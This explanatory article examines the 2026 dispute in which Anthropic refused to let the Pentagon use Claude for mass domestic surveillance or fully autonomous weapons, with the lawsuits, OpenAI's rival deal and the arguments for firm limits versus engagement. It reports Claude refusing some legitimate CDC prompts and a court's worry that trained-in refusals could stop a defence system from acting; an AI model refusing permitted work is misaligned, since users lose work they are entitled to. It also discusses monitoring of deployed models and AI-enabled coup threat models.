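# Whether AI companies may set limits on how governments use their models

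## What a usage red line is and how the 2026 dispute began

A handful of companies make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and sell access on terms that limit what customers, including governments, may do with the models. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, demanded that one of its suppliers, Anthropic, give up the last two limits it was holding to. Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, refused. Within a week the government had moved to exclude it from defence work, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had announced its own agreement with the department.

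The two limits concerned mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human decision. Much of the argument since has been about whether the company that built the model or the government that bought it gets to decide on such uses.

### Ways of applying a limit

A usage red line is a use that a supplier says it will not permit to any customer, at any price or under any pressure. In this dispute the customer is a government. The term is narrower than "usage restriction", which covers routine limits. *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), a comment published by the London think tank Chatham House in the week after the refusal, notes that suppliers very commonly limit where, or in which industries, customers may use a technology. On that view, the affair might look like an ordinary contract dispute.

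Most usage restrictions are negotiable, and most of Anthropic's were. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company's account in one of the lawsuits that followed, Anthropic has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. But it wrote a special addendum for government customers, and it was willing to loosen the terms again when the Pentagon asked for fewer restrictions. It refused to change two of them, and these are the red lines.

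A developer can hold a customer to a limit in three ways. The simplest is a contract term in which the customer agrees not to use the model for a given purpose. This doesn't change the software. If the customer breaches the term, the developer can object, stop supplying the model or sue, but it first has to find out about the breach, which is hard when the work is secret.

A developer can also train the model to decline certain requests. These refusals work wherever the model is used, without anyone monitoring it, but they are imprecise because a model often cannot distinguish a legitimate user from a dangerous one. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Judge Rita Lin, who recounted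 the episode in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), found no sign that the agency suspected malice or disliked the fix.

The remaining means is monitoring, in which separate software checks activity while the model runs and can block it. Monitoring can catch what training missed. But someone has to run the monitor and read its output, so a developer can rely on monitoring only if it has access to the system where the customer runs the model.

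Commercial Claude has all three. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic built for national security customers, has a much weaker set, as the Northern District of California described it. Its monitor records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the government would test before using. Judge Lin therefore called the usage policy for Pentagon work a "purely contractual limit".

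A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington described the dispute differently. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) also started from Anthropic's refusal to relax contractual prohibitions. But according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority then discussed restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested. The judges reasoned that a company willing and able to enforce its contract through training might leave the Pentagon with a defence system that failed to act when needed.

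These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages. Judge Lin was describing Anthropic's power over a model after delivery, and by then the government had backed away from its claim that the company kept a back door. The appeals court was concerned with what Anthropic can do before delivery, and Anthropic concedes in its brief that it can influence a model's behaviour until deployment. The red lines were therefore only written promises for the Pentagon's existing models. The separate worry that Anthropic might train them into a later model was harder to dismiss.

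### What the two lines covered

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, which set out what the company would not allow and why.

The first line was against mass domestic surveillance, which means collecting or analysing information about a country's own residents at scale, without individual suspicion. It doesn't cover watching a single suspect at home or watching foreigners in any number, and Amodei said that Anthropic supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. As an example of the danger, he noted that American agencies can already legally buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a capable model could assemble them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and for huge numbers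 of people. He argued that the law had not caught up. Anthropic therefore deliberately drew the line to exclude some lawful conduct, since the contract already confined the Pentagon to lawful uses and a promise to avoid illegal surveillance would have added nothing.

The second red line was against lethal autonomous warfare, the use of weapons that select and attack targets with no human making the decision. Amodei called these "fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to partly autonomous weapons, and called those used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but objected that current models are not reliable enough to run them and that proper oversight does not yet exist. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, and that the Pentagon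 had not accepted.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), issued the next day, gave reliability as the reason for the weapons line and fundamental rights as the reason for the surveillance line. Better models could at least partly remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would strengthen the objection to mass surveillance by making it easier. In private, the company relied on technical arguments for both lines. Amodei told the Pentagon by email that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. In its court complaint, quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic added that it had never tested Claude for either use.

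The terms were permissive outside those two areas. The Northern District of California found that, as of January 2026, the policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. Amodei listed modelling and simulation, and operational planning, among the uses already under way. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a conservative outlet's account of the appeal ruling, adds weapons development.

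Scientific American's February 2026 article *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reported doubts about how clearly the exceptions were defined. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that many lawyers were still working out what "illegal surveillance of Americans" means. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said that on a simple definition, asking an AI to look at any mass of data is mass surveillance. He thought the red line on weapons was narrow enough to manage but saw problems with uses that fall just outside it. The Israeli military has reportedly used systems called Lavender and Gospel to generate long target lists, which a human operator then approves. Because a human makes the decision, this use does not cross the line, even if the operator checks very little.

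A senior administration official complained to the news site Axios of a "considerable gray area" and said that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier. Amodei (2026) replied for Anthropic on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the company's exceptions concerned broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. That answers the charge of meddling but does not settle who decides whether a borderline operation falls inside a forbidden area. In practice the Pentagon decided, because Anthropic could not monitor compliance with the contractual limit.

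### How the dispute unfolded

Claude reached American defence and intelligence agencies in 2024. Anthropic says it began supporting the military that June, and late that year it made Claude available on a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir and cleared up to the "secret" level. Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, this made Claude the first large language model used in classified systems.

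Anthropic's work with the government expanded through 2025. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov through partner platforms in March. In July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the company announced a deal with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. A Pentagon security agency also granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The terms included the two red lines throughout, and the federal court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk.

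The Pentagon changed its position in the autumn (in September, according to Anthropic). During talks about a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, the Pentagon began to insist on an all-lawful-uses clause. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, without further limits from the supplier. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language on the issue.

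Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, during that negotiation, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for a role in approving operations, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it sought any control beyond the usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, at least one of the limits was not a red line in the strict sense, because Anthropic was willing to grant exceptions to it.

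The disagreement became public in January 2026. On 3 January US special operations forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir. Scientific American reported that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether this was true, and that the question alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic disputed that the question signalled disapproval. Before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to the use. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language, which made the demand a general policy rather than a term aimed at one supplier. Later that month Amodei published a long essay that called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies.

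Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to the undisputed account in the Northern District of California's order, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he warned, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding under US procurement law that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, and it lets the government exclude those products.

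In his statement of 26 February, Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede". He called the threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to national security. He also wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic would help it switch to another provider if it chose to.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. His post went further than the threat of 24 February. It said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct any commercial activity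 with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. News of OpenAI's agreement came the same day, and OpenAI said that engagement under it would better protect similar limits.

The formal papers arrived the following week, while talks were still going on. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Later that day Anthropic received notices, dated 3 March, of designations under two laws. One was Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the Pentagon's own national security systems. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a broader statute that could lead to exclusion across the government. Amodei read the Section 3252 letter as covering only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon, much less than Hegseth's post had claimed. According to National Law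 Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued over both designations on 9 March, and the courts have since split.

### Legality, legitimacy and effect

People who argue about the refusal often confuse three questions. One is whether a company has a legal right to refuse. There is little disagreement on that narrow point. Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and Judge Lin treated it as undisputed that the Pentagon can pick another vendor. The legal dispute is over what the state may do to a company that refuses, whether by compelling it to supply or by shutting it out of other business.

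Whether refusing is morally legitimate is separate from the legal question. Daily Nous' *Anthropic’s Statement on the Department of War’s Demands*, a post on a news site for academic philosophers, recommended Amodei's text to people working on political philosophy, the philosophy of war and business ethics, though it granted that the text might be a marketing tactic. Hegseth's complaint on 27 February that "unelected tech executives" wanted a veto over military operations also concerns moral legitimacy. Court rulings for Anthropic would not weaken that complaint, and a defeat would not show that the company had been wrong to refuse.

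Whether refusing makes anyone safer depends on the market and the customer. Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests substitution, meaning that another supplier provides what the first one refused. Where substitution is easy, a refusal can be lawful and admirable without preventing the surveillance or the weapon. Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. It said this to reassure readers that the limits did not hinder the military, but it also implies that they had not yet prevented anything. Anthropic's knowledge of their effect was limited, however, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

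Most positions on the dispute fit one of three views. One is the firm-line view, that a company's refusal to allow certain government uses is itself a safety measure. Anthropic acted on this view in February 2026.

On the engagement view, a company protects the public better by supplying the state and shaping how it uses the models from the inside. OpenAI defended its agreement with the Pentagon on these grounds.

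The Pentagon takes the state-authority view, which holds that public institutions, not suppliers, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. MeriTalk reported that Michael welcomed the September appeal ruling as an assurance that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

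## The case for firm lines as a safety measure

AI developers usually use "safety measure" to mean work on the model itself, such as testing it for dangerous abilities or training it to decline harmful requests. Supporters of firm lines also count refusing a government customer as a safety measure. They need to argue for this, because the Pentagon could ask other companies for whatever Anthropic withheld, and a limit in a contract doesn't change the software.

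Supporters of firm lines cite what a developer knows about its model, a gap in American surveillance law, and the loss of people who could refuse orders when AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials. They also argue that when a company keeps one promise despite a heavy loss, its other promises become easier to believe. The strength of these arguments depends heavily on what rival suppliers do.

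### What the developer knows about its model

Amodei's case against fully autonomous weapons was mostly about product safety. A developer trains the model, tests it before release and hears about its failures from customers of every kind, while each customer sees only its own use. A developer that knows its product is unfit for a purpose where failure kills people should not sell it for that purpose, whatever the buyer wants. Amodei added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not match the judgment that professional troops exercise every day.

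The line falls at the human decision because the human is a second check. Suppose, for illustration, that a model wrongly marks 1 in every 100 objects as a target and that a human reviewer catches nine out of ten of those errors. Over 10,000 objects, the system would attack about 100 wrong targets without review and about 10 with it. Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same inputs, so a whole fleet of drones can make the same mistake at once.

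Amodei cited no test or error rate to support his claim that current models are too unreliable, and he did not say how reliable a model would have to be. With no tests of Claude in weapons, Anthropic was reasoning from how its models fail elsewhere. That is a fair reason to refuse to supply an untested component for a weapon, but a weaker reason to refuse indefinitely, since the Pentagon can run its own trials and knows more than any software company about combat conditions. Anthropic's offer of joint research is consistent with refusing only for now.

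Some employees of Anthropic's competitors agreed with it. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*, reported that more than 30 employees of the two companies filed an amicus brief, a submission by outsiders to a lawsuit, hours after Anthropic sued on 9 March. The signatories included Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind. They signed in a personal capacity, according to *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach*, a page by Protect Democracy, which filed the brief for them. The page describes the weapons line as applying to "currently available AI systems", the same time limit that Amodei put on it. The signatories' support is expert opinion, not measurement, but it is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own word because they build models that compete with Claude and their employers stood to gain from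 Anthropic's exclusion.

Face recognition, an older technology, shows how badly an agency can go wrong when it trusts a system too far. In March 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) offered the appeals court in Washington a brief supporting Anthropic, attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They counted at least 12 people whom American police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested after face recognition software misidentified them. But police officers made those arrests, so a line that only requires a human decision would not have caught the errors.

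### Surveillance law and purchased data

The surveillance line adds something to an all-lawful-uses clause only if the law leaves a gap.

Phone apps, websites and credit bureaus produce records of where people go, what they read and whom they know, and data brokers compile these records into profiles and sell them. Government agencies are major customers. The ACLU and CDT cite a January 2021 memorandum in which the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. The agency kept the American data in a separate database, and staff needed only internal approval to search it. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets users draw a shape on a map, see the tracked devices inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Several other parts of the Pentagon have bought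 "netflow" records, which can reveal a person's web browsing.

Neither of the two main statutes clearly stops agencies from buying data from brokers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to obtain a warrant, court order or subpoena before they demand certain data from communications and computing providers. Data brokers are not such providers, so the Act does not restrict what an agency buys from them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) regulates several kinds of national security surveillance but does not explicitly mention purchases from brokers, and the Pentagon maintains that the law does not cover them. The Pentagon's 2016 manual counts information that anyone can buy as "publicly available". It lets staff deliberately collect such information about Americans if they reasonably believe that a departmental function requires it.

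That leaves the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not cover some kinds of records that people have shared with a third party. The Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that the government needs a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's past phone locations from a network operator. The Defense Intelligence Agency has called *Carpenter* a narrow decision that does not address purchases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, has described other ways around the ruling, including that the seller can consent to the sale without asking the person the data describes.

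Until recently, the harm from purchased data was limited because the data took so much work to use. A file might hold the movements of thousands of phones with no names attached. Analysts could work out whose phones they were and add browsing records and social media posts, but the ACLU and CDT estimate that this would have taken dozens of people weeks or months. AI can do the matching quickly and for everyone in the file. Each purchase is as lawful as it was before, and neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has addressed the use of AI to combine them.

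In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation held in public. Nobody could have listened to that many conversations, but a capable model could transcribe them all and infer the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. He says he would support new civil-liberties legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to deal with such cases.

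Even a law that covers surveillance may not limit it in practice. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of virtually every phone call to, from or within the United States. The statute it relied on allowed the government to obtain records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations, and officials had secretly interpreted that word to include records of essentially all domestic calls. The public found out through leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, published by the law and national security site Just Security shortly before Anthropic's deadline, argues that a company that agrees to all lawful uses does not know what it has agreed to and cannot audit it afterwards, because the meaning of "lawful" can depend on classified interpretations.

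This part of the case for firm lines is well documented, at least as the law stood in March 2026. Although the ACLU and CDT are advocates with a long record of suing over surveillance, they take the purchases and the narrow readings of *Carpenter* largely from the agencies' own memoranda and letters. This evidence shows what the Pentagon could lawfully have done with a model, but not what it planned to do.

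Few supporters think company contracts are the right permanent remedy. Zeff reported that the OpenAI and Google employees described developers' restrictions as a vital safeguard in the absence of public law. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU praised Anthropic for speaking out and said in the same statement that Congress must act.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen saw hypocrisy in this, writing that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin (2026), who had himself campaigned for oversight of frontier AI, responded in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that a person can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. This answers the charge of inconsistency. Wiblin addressed the charge that refusal is undemocratic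 separately.

### Refusals by soldiers and refusals by suppliers

A government that wants to repress its own population has so far needed many people to do the work, and some of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that even dictators rely on others to stay in power, because military force requires personnel and government action requires civil servants. It argues that a small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy, by using AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

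Amodei made the same argument about both of Anthropic's lines. He said that people often refuse to go beyond a certain level of cruelty, which limits what an autocrat can order, and that machines would remove this limit. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armed forces and intelligence services on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around these safeguards. His main fear about autonomous weapons was that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

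On this reasoning, a supplier that can refuse provides a check that soldiers and officials used to provide. If no officer has to agree to fire and no clerk has to agree to compile the list, the supplier may be the last party outside the chain of command whose agreement the government needs. A firm line would also bind future office-holders. Wiblin suggested that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such a contract term because it could restrain a less scrupulous successor.

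A supplier's limits are a poor substitute for a soldier's refusal, though. A soldier refuses a particular order when it comes, knowing roughly what it involves, whereas a supplier rules out a whole category of use in advance and, in a classified system, may never learn what happened. Anthropic's contractual limits could not have stopped an unlawful order in progress. To replace the soldier's refusal fully, a developer would have to train the model to refuse, the possibility that alarmed the appeals court.

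An army contains thousands of people who might each refuse, whereas frontier AI comes from a handful of companies whose leaders may have ambitions of their own. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list the leaders of frontier AI projects among the most likely plotters, alongside heads of state and military officials. Amodei also ranked AI companies as a danger, below the Chinese Communist Party and other governments, and called for close scrutiny of how they are run. He suggested that oversight of powerful military AI might have to involve branches of government other than the executive. A court or legislature could check the executive as a supplier would, and has a better claim to that role. The loss of human refusals is therefore a good reason for someone outside the executive to be able to say no, but a weaker reason for that someone to be the supplier.

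### Whom the lines protect

Some people who share Anthropic's worries object that its lines are too narrow. The surveillance line covers only Americans, so the Pentagon could have used Claude to build the same detailed profiles of people in other countries without crossing it.

The weapons line applies in every country, but only to fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 four organisations filed an amicus brief in support of neither side. According to Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), they argued that Anthropic's line fails to address the unlawful danger to civilians from the Pentagon's semi-autonomous use of AI. A rule about fully autonomous weapons does not protect a foreign civilian who is killed because a hurried officer approved a machine's suggestion.

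Americans may also get less protection than the wording suggests. Section 702 of FISA authorises surveillance aimed at foreigners abroad. The ACLU and CDT say the surveillance has nearly 300,000 targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans in touch with the targets. The government keeps these messages for years, and analysts search them without a warrant. The two groups noted press reports that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its tools on information collected under FISA, which may include this material. They said this raised important questions about how the company defined mass domestic surveillance.

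Anthropic's best reply is that the line matches the danger it was meant to address. Amodei's rule in the January essay was that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. A government can jail its own residents, dismiss them from their jobs and rig their elections, but it usually can't do these things to foreigners. Profiles of the whole domestic population can therefore help a government stay in power in a way that profiles of a foreign population cannot. A company that refused all intelligence work would also have had no defence contract in which to set limits.

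This explains why a line against domestic surveillance should come first, but it does not fit Anthropic's stated reason, that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. If the right is fundamental, foreigners presumably have it too. In his essay, Amodei went further than the contract. He proposed an international taboo on the worst abuses and suggested that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity.

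In his January essay, Amodei named domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as the two "bright red lines". He considered autonomous weapons a harder case because they have legitimate uses in defending democracies, and he asked for extreme care and guardrails. Yet the two contract exceptions that Anthropic defended in February included autonomous weapons but not propaganda. Those exceptions were terms in a negotiation with one customer, not a complete list of what the company's own arguments would rule out.

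### When rivals can fill the gap

All of the arguments so far rest on the assumption that refusing a use makes it less likely. Whether it does depends on how easily the government can find a substitute, and the effect of substitution is easy to underestimate.

Suppose Anthropic refuses a government use of its model, and three rivals could each supply it instead. The government needs only one willing seller, so the use stays blocked only if all three rivals also refuse. If each refuses independently with probability *p*, the chance that all three do is *p*³. The use stays blocked 51% of the time if each rival is 80% likely to refuse, and 12.5% of the time if each is 50% likely to refuse. For a 90% chance of blocking the use, each rival would have to be about 97% likely to refuse.

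The weak point is that the companies decide separately. If they instead made one commitment that they kept or abandoned together, and it had a 0.8 probability of surviving, the use would stay blocked 80% of the time, even though no company had become more principled.

A shared commitment also changes what each company gains by refusing. A company that refuses loses the contract for certain, but its refusal prevents the use only if the other two also refuse. If each of them is 80% likely to refuse, both do so 64% of the time; if each is 50% likely, both do so 25% of the time. A company that expects the others to sell can therefore tell itself that refusing would achieve little, and once it sells, the others have the same excuse. A joint public promise counters this by giving each company reason to expect the others to refuse. Each is still tempted to sell, because the first to break the promise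 wins the contract, and a promise with no penalty may not last.

Just Security urged the companies to act together on this reasoning. Only a few frontier models exist, so their makers have leverage over even a very large customer, but only if they use it collectively. Just Security also argued that rivals should hold firm out of self-interest. Companies that enable large-scale harm have found that contractual distance from it gives them little protection once the public finds out. Facebook's reputation suffered for years because of its role in the ethnic cleansing in Myanmar.

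Employees tried to bring about such a commitment. On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 people at the two companies had signed an open letter of solidarity with Anthropic's limits. The letter had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" (Newswav, *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*). A separate appeal asked the leaders of Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's advances and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*). But employees cannot commit their employers, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reportedly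 accepted classified work without restrictions before Anthropic's deadline passed.

The example treats a use as either blocked or not, so it understates what refusal can achieve. Claude was then the only model integrated into the military's classified systems, according to Just Security, and the government gave itself up to six months to replace it. Even if a rival eventually steps in, a refusal can still delay the use and may leave the government with a less suitable model. Legislators could use the delay to pass a law, but if they do not, the firm line has only postponed the use.

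### Credibility and the pledge to pause

Whatever rivals do, a company's refusal can help outsiders judge whether it is sincere. AI companies make many promises about testing, security and restraint that outsiders can rarely verify. Keeping a promise under threat is better evidence of sincerity than keeping an easy one, because a company that regarded its principles as advertising would keep the easy promise too but would probably give way under threat.

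Just Security argued that if the companies drop their limits as soon as a powerful customer objects, the public will conclude that the limits were marketing slogans and will doubt every later claim the companies make about governing themselves. Other customers would also learn that pressure works. Anthropic declared on 27 February that no amount of intimidation or punishment would change its position, so it now has more to lose from a retreat, which would be conspicuous.

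The strength of the evidence depends on how much Anthropic lost by refusing. It put its Pentagon agreement and its business with military contractors at risk, but once the formal letter arrived, Amodei told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Refusal can also attract customers and staff who admire it. Anthropic couldn't be certain of any of this on 26 February, when it had to decide, so what it was prepared to risk is a better guide to its motives than what it eventually lost.

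The technology analyst Ben Thompson thought the risk was foolish. He argued that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, no government will tolerate a private company that controls it, and Anthropic had to accept a subservient position or face destruction. Wiblin replied that a reaction can be predictable and still be unacceptable. He also doubted that the government acted out of fear of private power, since that fear would have led it to act against the whole industry, not one company in a contract dispute. Wiblin's reply is fair but incomplete. Thompson's warning concerns safety as well as prudence, because a developer can no longer hold any line if the state destroys it.

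Anthropic loosened another promise in the same week, which is more awkward for the credibility argument. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of more capable models, had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February, the day that Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause under the new version if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Critics can reasonably ask why two narrow contract terms should show that the company is reliable when it had just weakened a much broader commitment.

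A defender can answer that a promise to refuse certain uses works differently from a promise to pause development. If one developer pauses and its rivals do not, the rivals still build equally dangerous models, and the developer that cared most about safety falls behind. A company that refuses a use loses a customer but stays at the frontier, where it can still do research and influence the rest of the industry.

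The answer is only partly convincing, because if competition excuses a company from pausing development, it could equally excuse a company from refusing a use that someone else will support. Anthropic accepted that reasoning for development and rejected it for surveillance and weapons. Its conduct in February is therefore good evidence that it will keep a limit on use when a government threatens the company, but no evidence that it will keep a burdensome limit on development when competitors are close behind.

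Amodei had described the underlying problem a month earlier, in connection with biological weapons. Anthropic's filters block dangerous biological outputs and account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Not every competitor has such filters, and those that do are not required to keep them. He called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company can cut its costs by dropping the protection, and wrote that no company could solve it alone. He thought voluntary industry standards might help, but that defence might ultimately require government action.

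## The case for engagement with the state

A company that refuses a government customer gives up whatever influence it had over the work. If a less careful supplier then takes the contract, the refusal may have made the unwanted use more likely. Supporters of engagement therefore argue that a careful company should take the contract, build its limits into the product and the working relationship, and object from the inside when it sees something wrong. Microsoft defended its military work on similar grounds in 2018.

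OpenAI made a detailed case for this view in the days after it signed with the Pentagon. It said it shared both of Anthropic's red lines and had a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The two companies disagreed about what to do when the customer insists on a clause allowing all lawful uses.

### OpenAI's reasons for signing

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, gave two reasons for the agreement: the American military needs strong AI models because its potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems, and OpenAI wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic. It also told the government it opposed the supply chain risk designation.

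Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the decision the same day in a question session on X, much of which appears in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. He said the industry had told the Pentagon that AI would be decisive in geopolitical conflict and that China was rushing ahead, but had then declined to help and implied that the officials were "kind of evil". He did not think he would react well to that either.

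Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal and that it looked bad. He said that if it calmed the conflict, OpenAI would "look like geniuses", and if not, people would keep calling the company rushed and careless. The deal did not calm the conflict at first, since the formal designations of Anthropic came four days later.

The haste fits poorly with another part of OpenAI's account. The company wrote that it had stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready. Altman said that it had long planned to do only unclassified work and that the Pentagon had proved flexible that week. The safeguards may well have been ready by then, but the dispute with Anthropic seems to have determined the timing.

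Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, put the contract's value at a few million dollars, which is less than 0.05% of the company's annual revenue of more than $20 billion. If she is right, immediate revenue is an unlikely motive. But OpenAI may have hoped for later gains, since a small first contract can lead to bigger ones, and Just Security had warned that defence partnerships tend to bring large, stable contracts and political goodwill.

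Mulligan also argued that a usage policy guarantees nothing by itself. Her colleague Boaz Barak, who works on alignment and safety, said that people at Anthropic "had unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff". According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Barak's point was that technology companies would always be somewhat at the mercy of how the Pentagon read the terms. This is a serious criticism of Anthropic's position, because the company had no way to monitor compliance with its limits. But it is a stronger reason to add other safeguards to a written prohibition than to accept a looser one.

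### How a supplier might help from inside

The simplest argument for staying is that a worse supplier may replace one that leaves. If every company with limits left, the Pentagon's classified work would go to companies such as xAI, which had reportedly set none. Just Security anticipated this argument and suggested that a business leader who used it might be engaged in "cynical opportunism". That criticism concerns motive, and a cynical supplier with working safeguards could still protect people better than a sincere one that has left.

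A supplier that is present can also notice problems nobody foresaw when the contract was written. For example, an analyst might start by asking about a foreign target and gradually move on to the target's American friends. A company that has only a written promise may never find out. OpenAI said its agreement would put its own cleared engineers alongside government users and let it adjust its safeguards as it learned. According to Fortune (2026), Altman told staff on 27 February that the government would not force the company to override a model's refusal.

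A company can, however, work closely with a government and still keep firm limits. Anthropic had supplied the military since June 2024, and it could in principle have asked to have its engineers present as well as for its two prohibitions. This mechanism therefore supports working closely with the customer, but it does not show that a company should give up a red line to do so.

The terms one company agrees with the government might also become the industry standard. OpenAI hoped its agreement would open a path for other companies, and on 2 March it announced that the Pentagon planned a working group of its own officials, AI developers and cloud providers. If all suppliers held to the same terms, the Pentagon could not turn to a laxer one, just as it could not if they all refused together.

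But OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, which is much weaker than requiring every company to accept them. A company that wants fewer limits can still sign a looser contract. The precedent could even hold stricter companies back, since the Pentagon can answer any request for a firmer prohibition by pointing out that OpenAI signed without one. Common terms raise standards only if they bind the least careful supplier, which would require the Pentagon to want them or Congress to impose them.

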